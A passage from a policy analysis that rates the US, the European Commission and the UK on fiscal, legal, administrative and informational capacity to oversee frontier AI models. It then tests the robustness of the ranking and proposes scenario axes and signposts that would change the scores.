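| European Commission | 2 (1–3) | 3 (2–3) | 2 (1–2) | 1 (1–2) |
| United Kingdom | 3 (3–4) | 1 (0–1) | 3 (2–3) | 2 (2–3) |

### The United States

The fiscal score is 1 because CAISI gets $10 million a year with no guaranteed minimum. An assessor could justify a 2 by counting part of the export-control bureau's much larger budget, or the National Security Agency's secret spending on AI tests.

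Legal capacity gets a 2. The government can stop a model within hours, but only by relying on a disputed reading of export law, and it has no general power to make a developer hand over information. The range around this score is wide because no court has ruled on that reading. A ruling for the government would support a 3, while a ruling against it would leave the government with little power beyond choosing what it buys.

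Administrative capacity gets a 1 because CAISSI is small, has no permanent director and can't decide for itself what to publish, although its staff are skilled. The White House may soon control the office more directly. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported, citing The Information, that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials there. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, whom the Commerce Secretary had invited about six months earlier to help manage the office. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

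The plan would take three experienced people out of an office that can afford a few dozen specialists at most. Being closer to the president might give them more influence, but the move isn't a reason to raise the score until someone can point to a finding that changed a decision.

Informational capacity is the hardest American score to judge. CAISI has voluntary agreements with five leading developers and helps test models before release, which matches the description of a 2. NIST says CAISI leads unclassified evaluations, so an outsider can't tell how much the government learns from classified ones. That uncertainty could justify a 3. But companies can leave the agreements, and ABC News reported that, as of November, the administration had not said how it would monitor whether developers were keeping the promises in their September safety accord.

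### The European Commission

The Commission has the strongest powers of the three governments. Officials can require information and access, and they reserve the right to interview a company's staff during an investigation (McNeil 2026, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*). The AI Office has also acted quickly, sending its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The score is 3 because no court has tested these powers and they may not cover research before a model's release. If they don't cover it, a 2 would be fairer.

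Reported staff numbers for the AI Office should be added together with care. In late July, The Next Web reported that the office's unit for evaluating the most advanced models had 36 people. A few days later, McNeil wrote that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. These figures total 74, but Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, summarises New York Times reporting from late September that put the office's safety unit at only about 40. The new staff may have joined other units or not yet started, or the two July reports may describe much the same team.

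If a thorough evaluation takes six specialists, a unit of 40 could run six at once, provided all 40 could test models and had no other work. That is a respectable number, so administrative capacity gets a 2. It doesn't get a 3 because enforcement expertise is still developing and the commissioners, who are politicians, control how far the office can go. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, has complained that enforcement falls short of what he wants.

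The fiscal score of 2 has a range from 1 to 3 because there is no good public figure for what the Commission spends on supervising frontier models. Five members of the European Parliament from different political groups warned in May that the office's resources didn't match its upcoming tasks. Legislators who want a bigger agency have a reason to say this, but the New York Times also found that limits on staff and budget had hampered enforcement.

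Informational capacity gets only a 1. Companies must notify the Commission of the largest models and keep documents on them, so officials know more than the public. The Commission has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, through which officials could learn of incidents that a company hides. But the trouble over Mythos suggests the AI Office did not regularly see leading models before release, at least until it gained its powers. If it now uses those powers to obtain access, the score should rise.

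### The United Kingdom

Britain has the best-funded evaluator. The AI Security Institute puts its funding at £66 million a year, with long-term commitments. In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for it. If the institute spent this over three years, its annual budget would rise to £106 million, which could soon raise the score from 3 to 4.

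According to the same announcement, OpenAI and Anthropic will provide a new government biosecurity laboratory with up to £200 million in credits for using their models. That is three times the institute's regular annual funding. A government that depends on two developers for this much help has more to lose from a dispute with them, although the laboratory will not oversee the companies and there is no evidence that the credits have influenced anyone.

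Administrative capacity gets a 3. The institute has more than 100 technical staff, and its leaders include people who previously led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But it belongs to a government department and has not yet had to defend an unwelcome finding against a hostile minister, so the range extends down to 2.

Legal capacity is the obvious weakness. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether the institute would receive statutory powers, Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied for the government that regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use. Asked a similar question in the House of Lords that October, about "binding regulatory functions", Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, stressed the institute's commitment to research. A year later the position was beginning to shift. The government was considering how companies might report serious AI incidents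 and near misses, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The government has also banned the use of AI to make intimate images of people without their consent.

Britain gets a 1 because laws like that ban give the state some power over AI products. An assessor who counts only powers over how developers train and test their models would give a 0.

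The institute tests the most capable models before their release, so the informational score is 2. The score would be 3 if the institute's testers could also see how developers use their models internally, but there is little public evidence on whether they can.

### Does the ranking survive?

The central scores put Britain first, the Commission second and the United States third, whether the assessor uses the average or the geometric mean.

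| Government | Average | Geometric mean | Minimum | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 2.25 | 2.06 | 1 | Legal |
| European Commission | 2.00 | 1.86 | 1 | Informational |
| United States | 1.50 | 1.41 | 1 | Fiscal and administrative |

All three governments have the same minimum score, so the minimum can't be used to rank them. The last column shows that each is weakest on a different dimension. Britain resembles Examiner, and one more legal point would double its product from 18 to 36.

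Caperna also describes methods that compare governments in pairs and need only the order of the scores. Britain scores higher than the Commission on three dimensions and lower on one. It scores higher than the United States on two, lower on one and the same on one. The Commission scores higher than the United States on three and lower on one. The order is therefore again Britain, the Commission, the United States, though Caperna warns that pairwise methods work poorly with few cases, and this comparison has only three.

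The rules' agreement offers limited reassurance because they all use the same scores. If Britain's legal score fell from 1 to 0, its average would drop to 2, level with the Commission's, and its geometric mean would drop to 0, putting it last. The drop to last place is partly due to the scale, since anything multiplied by zero is zero. On a scale from 1 to 5, the same change would leave Britain second.

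The ranges allow 13,824 combinations of scores for the three governments. Britain has the highest average outright in 64% of them, but the highest geometric mean outright in only 36%, mainly because half of the combinations give it a legal score of 0. Its lead is therefore fragile, though these percentages aren't probabilities, because they treat every score within a range as equally likely.

Weights matter as much as ranges. In a weighted average, as Caperna explains, the weights are rates of exchange between dimensions, so giving law twice the weight of money makes one legal point worth two fiscal points. With the central scores, the Commission scores higher than Britain if law has more than one and a half times the weight of each other dimension. An assessor who wants to know which government could make a developer change a model would readily give law that much weight. But if the question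 is which government best understands frontier models, the assessor might give law no weight at all, and Britain would then score well above the Commission.

Britain is best placed to evaluate models, the Commission is best placed to make developers comply, and the United States can act fastest. A claim that one of them has the greatest capacity overall depends mainly on how the assessor weights the dimensions and on a disputed score for British law.

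### Putting capacity into a scenario

Scenario writers describe several possible futures so that planners can prepare for more than one. In *The Art of the Long View* (1991), Peter Schwartz advises them to rank the forces at work by importance and uncertainty, then build scenarios around the two or three that rank highest on both. If they use two forces, each becomes an axis from low to high, and the four corners of the grid give four futures.

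Government capacity to oversee AI is a natural candidate for a scenario axis, and the geometric mean would give each government a position on it. A single axis is good enough when capacity is only part of the background. For example, a scenario about AI and jobs in 2030 may only need to distinguish a world in which regulators cope from one in which they don't. Hanson and Sigman could not separate the dimensions statistically, which gives some support to using a single axis to compare whole countries over decades.

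A single capacity score hides too much when the story is about oversight itself. Of the 625 possible sets of four scores, 68 average 2.5, including those of Examiner and Enforcer, which would behave very differently in a crisis. Suppose a developer is about to release a model that can design a dangerous virus. Examiner's testers find the problem a month before the launch, but the company can ignore their advice. Enforcer can stop the launch but may not learn of the danger until someone has misused the model. A writer who rated both governments "medium capacity" would have no basis for distinguishing these two outcomes.

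Events would also unfold differently under the real governments. British testers would have a good chance of finding the problem, but would then have to persuade the company to act. The Commission could order changes, but it might first have to establish what the model can do and whether the Act applies before release. US officials could stop the launch that afternoon if the finding reached them and they believed it.

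Four separate scores are the most accurate choice, but they would give 16 combinations even if each could only be high or low, which is too many for a small set of scenarios. A workable compromise is to plot governments on two axes, one for seeing and one for acting. The seeing score is the lower of the administrative and informational scores, because a government needs both data and people to interpret it. The acting score is the legal score. Britain then gets 2 for seeing and 1 for acting, the Commission 1 and 3, and the United States 1 and 2. Money mainly affects how quickly a government can move along either axis.

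The writer can instead use capacity and political will as the two axes if each scenario has a date. A grid works best when its axes can vary independently, since otherwise one of the corners describes an implausible world. Capacity and will are independent only for a while, because neglect eventually reduces capacity. A future with high capacity and no will is therefore believable in 2027 but much less so in 2035.

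### Events that would change a score

Schwartz also recommends choosing signposts, events that would suggest which future is arriving. For a capacity rating, a good signpost is an event that outsiders can observe and that would change a particular score. The signposts for this rating could all occur by the end of 2027.

| Event | Score that would change |
|---|---|
| Congress guarantees CAISSI at least $20 million a year | US fiscal, from 1 to 2 |
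| CAISSI gets a permanent director and regularly publishes findings on American models | US administrative, from 1 to 2 |
| A court rules that export controls don't cover the use of a model | US legal, from 2 to 1 |
| Several leading developers end their testing agreements with CAISSI | US informational, from 2 to 1 |
| The AI Office regularly tests leading models before release | Commission informational, from 1 to 2 |
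| A court rules that the AI Act doesn't cover internal testing | Commission legal, from 3 to 2 |
| Parliament requires frontier developers to report serious incidents | UK legal, from 1 to 2 |

Some events should not change the scores, even if they are widely reported. In October, President Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as the administration's AI czar. The appointment may show a greater will to act, but it added no testers or legal powers. If the Commission opens the formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that Stanciuc describes, it will be using a power already included in its legal score. That score should reach 4 only if the Commission makes a developer change how it tests or releases a model, and the order survives in court.

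The assessor should write down these rules before the events happen. Otherwise it is easy to raise a score after an impressive speech, or to lower it after a scandal that reveals a weakness already reflected in the score.
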